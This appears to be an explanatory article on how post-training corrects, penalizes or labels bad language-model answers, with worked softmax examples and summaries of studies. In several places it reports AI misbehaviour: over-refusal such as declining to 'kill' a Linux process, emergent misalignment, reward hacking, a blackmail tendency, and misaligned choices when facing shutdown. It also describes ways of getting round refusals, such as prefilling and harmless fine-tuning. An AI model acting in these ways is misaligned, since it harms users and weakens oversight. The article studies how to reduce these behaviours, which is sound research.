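# Correcting or Penalizing Mistakes: How Language Models Learn What Not to Do

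## What a trainer can do with a model's mistake

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing, after which it can answer almost any request fluently, including requests that nobody should get help with. A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves with users. Much of that work concerns mistakes, such as writing out a dangerous recipe or refusing a harmless question. Trainers can show the model a better answer, make the bad answer less likely without offering a replacement, train on a good and a bad answer together, or keep the bad answer in the training data with a warning attached. All four methods aim to make the bad answer rarer, but they change the model in different ways. Few experiments have compared them on the same mistakes, so much of the case for each relies on reasoning about how training works.

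### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in an answer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Even a typical answer of a few hundred tokens therefore has a tiny probability. Trainers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

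The network does not output probabilities directly. For each token it outputs a number called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to one, making one token less likely makes at least one other token more likely.

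Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model has only three tokens to choose from: "Sydney" with logit 2, "Canberra" with logit 1 and "Melbourne" with logit 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model will usually be wrong.

To fix this, a trainer defines a loss, a number that shrinks as the model gets closer to the desired behavior. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right token. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each logit rose slightly, and a gradient step moves every logit in the direction that lowers the loss. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the gradient of this loss as the predicted probability minus the target probability. The target is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the others, so a step of size 1 adds 0.76 to the logit of "Canberra" and subtracts 0.67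 from "Sydney" and 0.09 from "Melbourne". The new probabilities are roughly 55%, 36% and 9%. "Sydney" lost almost half its probability, even though the trainer specified only the right token, because a step toward one token lowers the logit of its most probable rival the most.

Real training takes far smaller steps and changes the logits indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. There are often billions of parameters, and the same ones produce the logits for every prompt, so a step on the question about Australia can also change answers to other questions. Training relies on this spillover because no one can write an example for every request, but it also means that training on one mistake can damage behavior elsewhere.

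### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the step just described to every token of an example answer, which makes the model more likely to write similar answers. A person or another model has to supply the example.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt and the trainer scores them. The score sometimes comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Otherwise it often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgments which of two answers people prefer. The update then makes an answer more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. As Lambert explains, the score usually applies to the whole answer, so the update rewards or penalizes all its tokens together.

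Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the two losses next to each other. In slightly simplified notation:

- SFT: −log π(y|x), averaged over answers y from a fixed outside source
- Reinforcement learning: −A(x, y) · log π(y|x), averaged over answers y that the model has just produced

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and A is the advantage, which compares the answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The formulas differ in who wrote the answers and in the term A, which SFT lacks. A can be negative, in which case training makes a bad answer less likely.

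Training is on-policy when it uses answers the model has just produced, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere. Lambert notes that in work on preferences, researchers often also use "on-policy" for answers from the model as it was before the current round of training.

If reinforcement learning beats SFT, the cause could be the negative scores or the on-policy answers, so the result alone doesn't show whether penalties help. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two possible causes on a science question-answering task, using a small Qwen model. They compared four methods, two on-policy and two offline, with one of each pair using negative examples. They measured forgetting, the loss of older skills while a model learns a new one. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, as did the two offline methods, but the on-policy methods preserved older skills better. So the negative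 examples did not explain the difference, at least on that task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Retaining by Doing*. Using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, they compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of SFT, one on a larger model's answers and one on correct answers the model itself had written before training began. Both kinds of SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. Both studies trained models on skills such as arithmetic and tool use, so they don't settle how best to remove a harmful behavior. They do show that comparing SFT with reinforcement learning is a poor test of correction against penalty, because the two methods can also differ in how recently the model wrote the answers it trains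 on, or whether it wrote them at all.

### Two ways to get a boundary wrong

A behavioral boundary is the line between what a model should and should not do, including which similar requests fall on each side. A model can err by doing what is forbidden or by refusing what is allowed. The second error, called over-refusal, often happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. Lambert gives the example of a 2023 chat model that was asked how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary command for stopping a program, and declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Such refusals have since become less common. Lambert attributes over-refusal to the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives), as well as to the training method.

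A trainer can easily eliminate either harmful answers or needless refusals by ignoring the other error. A model that refuses everything, for example, never helps a criminal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) therefore reports compliance rates on both harmful prompts, where compliance should fall, and harmless prompts that look harmful, where it should rise. Some of the harmless prompts come from the safe part of a test set called XSTest. Even a model that scores well on both kinds of prompt may refuse inconsistently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the common tests judge each prompt separately, so they cannot show whether rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would switch the model from answering to refusing.

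Requests that call for different responses can be very similar. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other asking the model to advocate or persuade, so a model cannot tell them apart by topic. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined an intervention that made three models refuse more harmful prompts, and measured how far each prompt lay from a classifier's threshold between harmful and harmless. The harmful prompts that the models still answered lay closer to the threshold than those they had begun to refuse, and the harmless prompts that they newly refused lay closer than those they still answered. Any treatment of a mistake near the boundary between harmful and harmless can therefore change how the model responds to similar requests, for better or worse.

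### Four treatments of a bad answer

The simplest way to handle a bad answer in the training data is to delete it. Deletion is a useful baseline for experiments, but the model learns nothing from the deleted answer. A trainer can instead make some use of the mistake in four ways.

Correction replaces the bad answer with a good one to the same prompt and trains the model to imitate the good one through ordinary SFT. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, did this with a collection of bad medical advice. A second model received each question with its bad answer and wrote an accurate replacement of similar length and tone.

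A penalty lowers the probability of the bad answer without specifying what should replace it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, give the basic form, the SFT loss with its sign reversed. They note that this loss has no target and no lower bound, so it sets no point at which training should stop. Other penalties are milder, including unlikelihood training, which uses the loss −log(1 − p).

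A preference pair is a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and training teaches the model to favor the good one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for training directly on such pairs. Wang and colleagues call an objective "composite" if it makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Reinforcement learning with negative scores is also composite, but it doesn't need ready-made pairs.

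Labeling keeps the bad answer and marks it as bad, for instance with a special control token. Training then proceeds as in SFT, and each step makes the bad answer more likely, but only when the mark is present. The trainer hopes the model will associate the behavior with the mark and avoid it when the mark is absent or when the prompt carries a mark for good answers.

The word "relabeling" causes confusion because researchers use it for two operations. One is correction, in which the trainer replaces the answer to a prompt, as in Epifano's medical data. The other is labeling, in which the trainer keeps the answer but changes its description. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), for example, the trainer first instructs the model to produce a correct answer to a problem. If the model fails, the trainer keeps the wrong answer in the data and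 changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", so the label is a sentence rather than a token.

A related technique, hindsight relabeling, treats a failure as a success at a different task. In robotics, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what the robot did in a video of a failed attempt, then replaces the original instruction with that description. *AgentHER* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. One language model writes a new user request that the failed run would fully satisfy, and a second checks that the run does satisfy it. The technique works for failures of skill, such as retrieving the wrong record, but it suits harmful answers badly because the matching request would itself be harmful, and the new example would teach the model to fulfil it.

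### One prompt, four answers

A small example lets us compare the treatments by arithmetic. Suppose a novelist asks a model for the phishing email that a character sends to a bank's customers, and the model has four possible answers.

| Answer | Content | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful: an email ready to send | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| B | The same harm, reworded | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| C | Safe and useful: a scene that conveys the fraud without a usable email | 0.15 | 1.10 |
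| D | A blunt refusal | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to each one, which gives 10, 6, 3 and 1, and then dividing each result by their sum, 20.

A and B commit the first kind of boundary error and together hold 0.80 of the probability, so a treatment that deals only with A may leave most of the problem in place or move it to B. D avoids the harm but also refuses the legitimate part of the request. C resembles the hand-picked answers from a fine-tuned Llama model in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026). Those answers help with the legitimate part of a request, decline the risky part and offer a safe alternative. A count of refusals alone would not show the value of C. Under the scoring rule in *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, for example, a reply that answers only part of a request does not count as a refusal,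 so A and C would get the same mark. An evaluation has to judge harm separately to tell them apart.

The example treats each answer as a single choice, although a real model builds it token by token. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, also represents the model's output as one softmax over all candidate answers. Each answer in the example has its own logit, which a step can change without changing the others. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, the kernel, a matrix that describes how a push on one logit moves the rest, is the identity here. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similar idealization to study single updates, and represents a push downward as a step with a negative learning rate. Because of these simplifications, the example can show how probability moves among the four answers but not how an update affects other prompts. Every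 update is one gradient step of size 1, much larger than a real one, to make its effect visible.

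## The case for correcting the mistake

Knowing that one answer is wrong gives little information about which answer is right, because a prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers, most of them gibberish. A correction supplies a good answer, so training can directly make that answer more likely. Training also has a natural stopping point, because the SFT loss falls toward zero and the updates shrink as the good answer becomes certain.

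Take the novelist's phishing email again, and suppose the trainer supplies answer C, the scene that conveys the fraud without a usable email. One gradient step that raises the log-probability of C has this effect:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful email | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| B: same harm, reworded | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| C: safe and useful scene | 0.15 | +0.85 | 0.38 |
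| D: blunt refusal | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The combined probability of the harmful answers falls from 0.80 to 0.57. B becomes less likely, although the trainer did not target it, because the step toward C lowers every other logit. The blunt refusal is as likely as before, so the model has not become safer by helping less. A second step would add only 0.62 to the logit of C and leave the harmful answers with a combined probability of 0.36.

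The result depends heavily on which answer the trainer supplies. If the correction were D, one step would leave the harmful answers with a combined probability of 0.67 and more than triple the probability of a blunt refusal. Good answers also take effort to write, although a model can do much of the writing. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model revises its own harmful answers. Trainers who find harmful examples in their data usually delete them, which takes far less work. Most experiments on correction therefore test whether it is worth the extra effort.

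### Correcting and deleting the same examples

Epifano tested this in September 2026 on the bad medical advice described earlier. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers named the effect in 2025, after a model that had learned to write insecure code also began to advocate harming humans.

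Epifano mixed 6,849 bad medical answers with the same number of harmless chat examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the mixture. Epifano randomly selected 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad answers and either left them alone, deleted them or had another model rewrite them, keeping the rest of the data the same. Each version of the data was used for three training runs of 857 steps, with different random seeds. A judge model rated how bad the advice was from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The originals averaged 81.0, and the rewrites in the 25% subset averaged 1.7.

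Each trained model then answered each of 56 open questions 20 times. A judge model scored the answers for coherence and alignment. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 out of 100. When the bad answers were left unchanged, the rate was 28.5%.

| Share of bad answers treated | Rate after deletion | Rate after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
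| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Rewriting clearly beat deletion at 25% and 50%, but at 10%, three runs were too few to distinguish the gap from chance. The size of the advantage is uncertain even at 25%, where the estimate is 7.3 percentage points with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 13.2.

Rewritten answers stay in the mixture and so dilute the bad advice, but they seem to have done more than that. After Epifano deleted half of the bad answers, a third of the remaining data was still bad advice. Rewriting a quarter of them instead left a higher share, 37.5%, yet the model was less misaligned (19.5% against 26.3%).

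Correcting bad answers also improved the model's medical advice. On 200 medical questions that Epifano kept out of training, the model with a quarter of its bad answers rewritten scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 than the one with the same answers deleted. When half were rewritten or deleted, the difference was 26.1 points. On multiple-choice medical exams, every model Epifano tested scored within about a point of the original overall, including those whose advice had become much worse.

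The 25% comparison gave the same result in other settings. On Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, rewriting led to a misalignment rate 5.1 points lower than deletion did. On a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the difference was 14.9 points. Epifano also tried 605 examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Training on them raised a hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the examples changed that score by 0.2 points, while replacing that quarter with honest attempts lowered it by 21.0. Epifano had decided in advance to require a drop of more than 21.3 points, half the increase from training, so he counts the result as unresolved. This model never became broadly misaligned, so the test covers only the behavior in the training examples.

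In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason that deletion did so little. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a smaller open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate, and training on a random 5%, about 300 examples, produced the full effect. In Epifano's experiment, more than 3,400 bad answers remained even after the largest deletion. If a few hundred bad examples are enough to cause the misalignment, partial deletion is an easy baseline for any method to beat. Epifano did not test finding and deleting every bad answer, which might leave little to correct.

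Some bad examples do more harm than others, so a trainer who can correct only some of them would want to start with the most harmful. Different methods of finding these worked best in the two studies. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence from its gradients. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Ranking examples by harmfulness gave a much smaller difference. Epifano also tried to rank examples by influence, but the ranking failed a test on fresh data, and a judge model that read the answers did better. Rewriting the quarter that the judge considered most harmful lowered the rate by 3.5 points more than rewriting a random quarter, and the judge cost only a few dollars to run.

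Epifano compared correction with deletion but not with a penalty, so the experiment does not show how correction compares with a penalty. The main experiment also adjusted only a very small set of added parameters in one layer, so the result may not carry over to full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Whether the correction has to match the mistake

A rewrite changes an answer's wording as well as its content. To separate the two effects, Epifano had the rewriter paraphrase a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, no better than with the original data. Using the dataset's own correct answers, written by GPT-4o, lowered the rate to 25.1%, close to the 24.8% from the rewriter's corrections. The improvement seems to come from accurate content, though three runs per condition are too few to rule out differences of a few points.

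A harder objection, which Epifano also raises, is that adding good data of any kind might help as much as correcting particular mistakes. Several of Epifano's results partly support this. In one condition, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and rewriting. Correcting answers to the original prompts kept its advantage in a second set of three runs, but those runs could not establish the advantage statistically.

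Good answers on quite different subjects also helped. Epifano took questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets from the website Stack Exchange and had a model answer them. Adding these answers to the full mixture, without deleting any of the bad advice, lowered the rate to 22.7%, achieving about two thirds of the improvement from rewriting. The answers did not measurably improve the medical advice. Asking the model to be especially careful and avoid harm, rather than simply to answer well, made no measurable difference.

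One result fits the objection less easily. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added answers to the Stack Exchange questions, the rate was 21.8% with the model's versions and 26.3% with the accepted human answers, which was hardly better than deletion alone. If any good answer would do, the human ones should have helped more. Perhaps the fine-tuned model learns from the style of a chat assistant's answers as well as their accuracy, but Epifano did not test this.

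Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found even stronger support for adding good data, this time in pretraining, the first stage of a model's development. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them how an AI assistant would act in scenarios such as an attempt to shut it down. Each question offered an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%.

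The new documents did not correct particular bad ones. They covered the same scenarios as the test questions, which could have made the test too easy, so Tice and colleagues also used questions with no matching documents. On those questions, the rate fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with the added documents. Doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

Epifano's final experiment concerns a model that has already learned the bad behavior. Starting from the models with a misalignment rate of 28.5%, Epifano trained each for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples:

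- Corrections of the original bad answers brought the rate down to 2.4%.
- Correct answers to other medical questions brought it down to 2.5%.
- Ordinary chat brought it down to 14.9%.

At this stage, it made no measurable difference whether the correct answers addressed the original mistakes. Their subject did matter, as medical answers worked far better than general chat. Epifano infers a reason from the training losses. The misaligned model already predicted the chat examples well, so their loss started low and barely moved, while its loss on correct medical answers was more than twice as high. Examples the model already predicts produce only small gradient steps, so they teach it little. If so, good data would help most where the model is wrong, even if it does not repeat the exact prompts.

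The models trained on ordinary chat also gave about twice as many answers that looked like refusals as those trained on corrections. A low misalignment rate on 56 questions does not prove that the tendency is gone, because misalignment can still appear after such repairs on prompts that resemble the original training data.

The objection is fairly strong for bad medical advice. Such advice is bad on almost any medical question, so good answers to other questions also push the model in the right direction. The objection may be weaker for behavioral boundaries. The novelist and a criminal could request the same email but should get different answers, and no amount of good advice about bicycles would teach the model to tell the two requests apart. A correction for the prompt that the model got wrong may therefore provide information that other good data lacks. Epifano did not test requests of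 this kind.

### Swapping answers and swapping labels

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda found a similar contrast in traits that nobody had planted. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), an informal research update from June, they studied habits that Gemini 3 Flash acquires in SFT. These include date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

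Engels and Nanda trained the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The answers came either from a larger Gemini model or from the original Olmo data, where other models had written them. Both traits appeared with the Gemini answers and not with the Olmo ones. Engels and Nanda then looked for the small group of prompts that mattered most to each trait. They found 734 prompts for date confusion, where an answer mentioned a date, and 540 for blackmail, where an answer involved role-play. Using Olmo answers for just the prompts in a trait's group, and Gemini answers for all the others, removed that trait. Dropping the group's prompts instead had almost no effect.

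Their explanation is that when the clearest examples of a behavior disappear, nearby behavior in the remaining examples "leaks in" and fills the gap. Replacing an example instead of deleting it opposes this leakage by showing the model a different way to respond. That fits the argument for a definite target, but the evidence is preliminary. The replacements were another model's answers, which nobody had written or checked as corrections. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when a user keeps insisting that the model is wrong, depended little on which model had written the answers.

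With preference pairs, a trainer can sometimes make a correction without writing anything. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the AI research company Goodfire tried this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) with OLMo 2 7B, which had picked up a weakness during DPO. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

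The preference data was part of the cause. In many pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected answers with how DPO had changed its responses. They selected the 30,000 most suspicious of about 378,000 pairs. Retraining the model without those pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, while retraining it with their labels swapped, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut them by 78%.

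This is limited evidence for correction, because a swapped pair combines a correction with pressure against the mistake, and the experiment does not show which of the two produced the extra gain. Epifano also notes that swapping did not beat removal when Xiao and Aranguri treated fewer pairs. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics, and both swapping and removal slightly increased over-refusal.

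A broader deletion did better than either. Twenty models had written the answers in the preference data, and Xiao and Aranguri traced much of the problem to four of them. When they removed every pair with an answer from any of the four, harmful responses fell by 84%, with no detectable loss in mathematics. It seems that deletion can work well when it removes the source of a problem and not just its most obvious examples.

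### Rewriting harmful text in pretraining

The same choice arises on a much larger scale in pretraining, where the bad examples are web pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe text, scored 1 to 3, to keep the facts and explain the harm. For example, a page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst text, scored 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into short educational articles about ethics.

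They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills. All the models had also received ordinary safety training and then some further training on mathematics problems, because harmless training like this often weakens the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
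| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Filtering out the harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in, while rewriting the text made the model safer. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe material never learns how to respond to it. Their comparison is less controlled than Epifano's because each stage adds a new kind of text, so the gains may come from the good material itself rather than from replacing the bad. The researchers found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful, although elsewhere in the paper they mention a modest increase in over-refusal.

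Their best-known result, a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, includes labeling. They inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, and the model learned to associate the token with harmful text. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses this association to steer the model's output. At each step, it compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the warning token is most likely. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% for models that had seen the token from pretraining onward and about 30% when it was introduced only in fine-tuning. Because the 8% model had also trained on the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education, its score does not measure the value of correction or labeling alone.

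A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), examined when to add these materials. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when the materials were introduced in the middle of pretraining, but with SafeBeam, introducing them at the beginning worked best.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting can also do worse than filtering. The researchers built a small artificial world of drugs and their effects to control everything a model read. In this world, a user may ask what a drug does, including whether it is dangerous, but may not ask which drug would cause a particular harm. The researchers either filtered out the forbidden kind of information or rewrote it to describe the harm as dangerous, then pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on the resulting data.

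After safety training, all the models refused direct requests, so Li and colleagues tried two ways around the refusals. In one, the attacker supplies the first word or so of the model's reply. This worked 30.6% of the time after filtering and 43.0% after rewriting. In the other, the model goes through further harmless training before it receives the harmful request. This worked 43.2% of the time after filtering and 62.0% after rewriting.

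Even after filtering, the models could work out forbidden answers from permitted text, since a sentence about what a drug does also reveals which drug causes the effect. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome stopped almost all the attacks but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Filtering out the forbidden text and inserting short safety verdicts into the rest did better, with attack success rates of 7.6% and 2.2% and no loss of accuracy.

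The results may conflict with Epifano's because some rewrites leave the harmful information in place. Epifano's bad medical answers were false, so replacing them with accurate ones removed the harmful content along with the error. In the artificial world, the forbidden facts were true, and a warning that an outcome is dangerous can still reveal which drug causes it. The novelist's scene carries the same risk, because if it reproduced the phishing email in full, readers could still use the email even if the narrator disapproved of it.

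## The case for penalizing the mistake

Penalizing a mistake requires only a judgment that the answer is bad, while correcting it requires writing a better one. The experiment with the artificial world of drugs showed that a rewrite can keep the harmful information it was meant to remove. Penalties therefore suit cases where people can easily recognize a bad answer but would struggle to write the ideal one, or where a program can check an answer but not produce one.

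Penalties also target the mistakes a model actually makes, because the trainer samples the model's own answers and lowers the probability of the bad ones. A correction from a person or a larger model may be text that this model would almost never write, and imitating it changes length and style as well as the fault. A penalty also leaves other good answers open. The novelist might be happy with a scene told by the fraudster, a victim or a bank clerk. Training the model toward one of these scenes lowers the logits of the others, while penalizing the harmful email raises the logits of all three.

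### How hard a penalty pushes

The bluntest penalty, the reversed SFT loss, minimizes log p, where p is the probability of the bad answer, and has no lower bound. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss with a floor:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

This loss is large when p is near 1 and is zero when p is 0. Its effect on a logit is the product of two slopes. The loss changes with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p), and p changes with its logit at a rate of p(1 − p). The downward push on the logit is therefore p. For log p, the product is 1/p times p(1 − p), or 1 − p.

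| Quantity minimized | Push on the bad logit | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −log(1 − p), unlikelihood | p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| p itself | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Minimizing log p, where p is the probability of the bad answer, pushes hardest when that answer is already very unlikely. The largest updates then target something users would hardly ever see, and because all prompts share the same parameters, those updates can damage other behavior. Unlikelihood training pushes less as the mistake becomes rarer. Trainers apply it token by token because a whole answer has such a low probability from the start that the push would be negligible.

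All three penalties raise the other logits in proportion to the probabilities those answers already have. In the novelist's example, the harmful email A has a probability of 0.50, where log p and unlikelihood push equally hard, so one step of either gives the same result:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful email | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
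| B: same harm, reworded | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 |
| C: safe and useful scene | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| D: blunt refusal | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

Penalizing A lowers its probability about as much as correction did, but the combined probability of the harmful answers falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, while a correction step toward C lowers it to 0.57. Most of the probability A lost went to B, which is now the most likely answer. A trainer who noticed this could penalize B next with another step on log p. That lowers the harmful total to 0.71 but raises A from 0.32 to 0.46. Two correction steps lowered the total to 0.36.

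The penalty does worse here because what replaces A depends on the model's existing tendencies. Adding a good answer to the loss doesn't always fix this, since training on preference pairs can lower the preferred answer's probability too, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### From repetition to contradiction

Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. Language models of the time tended to get stuck in loops, writing "Portuguese, Portuguese, Portuguese" to the end of the page. A penalty suits this fault well because software can easily detect a loop, and a text can continue in many acceptable ways without one.

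"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" tests a penalty for repetition on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. When the original model continued passages by always choosing the most probable next word, an average of 44.2% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Training on human text with a penalty on words that had already appeared, except where the repeated word was the right one, lowered the figure to 28.3%. In a further stage, the model wrote its own continuations, and the training penalized the words in any repeated four-word sequence. Adding 1,500 of these updates lowered the figure to 5.8%, or to 1.3% with beam search, which compares several continuations as it writes. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

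The gain from penalizing the model's own continuations supports the argument for basing training on what the model actually does. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability, rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. But the model also kept learning to predict human text throughout, which would have counteracted any damage the penalty began to do to its language.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That!*, asked whether the same loss used against repetition, a problem of form, could also teach a model not to contradict itself. They took pairs of conversational lines that people had labeled as consistent or contradictory, and applied ordinary training to the consistent pairs and the unlikelihood loss to the contradictory ones.

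Before this training, their dialogue model usually gave contradictory lines a higher probability than neutral ones, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from the line they contradict. Contradictory lines had an average perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral lines. In head-to-head comparisons, the neutral line got the higher probability only 18% of the time. After training, this rose to 78%, and the perplexity of contradictory lines rose to 248.9. On ordinary conversation, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. In a harder test with full dialogues, the share of comparisons in which the neutral line got the higher probability rose from 37% to 70%.

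The original model had not trained on the consistent pairs, so those pairs could in principle explain the improvement. That seems unlikely for the test on single lines, where the consistent and neutral lines became slightly less probable and nearly all of the change came from the contradictions.

In one example, training with the penalty taught the model to distinguish between nearly identical situations. It raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said they did. The model had learned to avoid the sentence only in the wrong context, which is what a behavioral boundary requires. However, the training data contained labeled examples of both consistent and contradictory statements, including about 110,000 contradictions. Researchers later tried unlikelihood in pretraining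 as an alternative to labeling.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

The most striking evidence for penalties comes from mathematics. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer and scores it +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. They noticed that the loss splits neatly into two parts:

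- Positive part: −Σ π(y|x), summed over the correct answers y
- Negative part: +Σ π(y|x), summed over the wrong answers y

Ordinary reinforcement learning minimizes the sum of a positive part, computed on correct answers, and a negative part, computed on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues trained models on each part separately. For a token with probability p in a correct answer, the positive part raises the token's logit by p(1 − p) and lowers the logit of every other token i by p · p(i), where p(i) is that token's probability. For tokens in wrong answers, the negative part makes the same changes with the signs reversed.

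Proponents see three advantages in penalizing wrong answers. First, the penalty's effect on a token scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When p is close to 1, as it often is with grammar, the penalty barely affects the ordinary language in a wrong answer. Second, the lost probability goes to alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have. Third, the updates stop once the model stops making the mistake, whereas rewarding correct answers keeps reinforcing the same ones and makes other correct solutions less likely.

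The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers compared positive-only and negative-only training with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that use both right and wrong answers. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. To estimate it, they sampled n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and averaged 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) across problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy. At high k, Pass@k shows whether the model can still find a correct route, even an uncommon one.

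On the MATH test problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |

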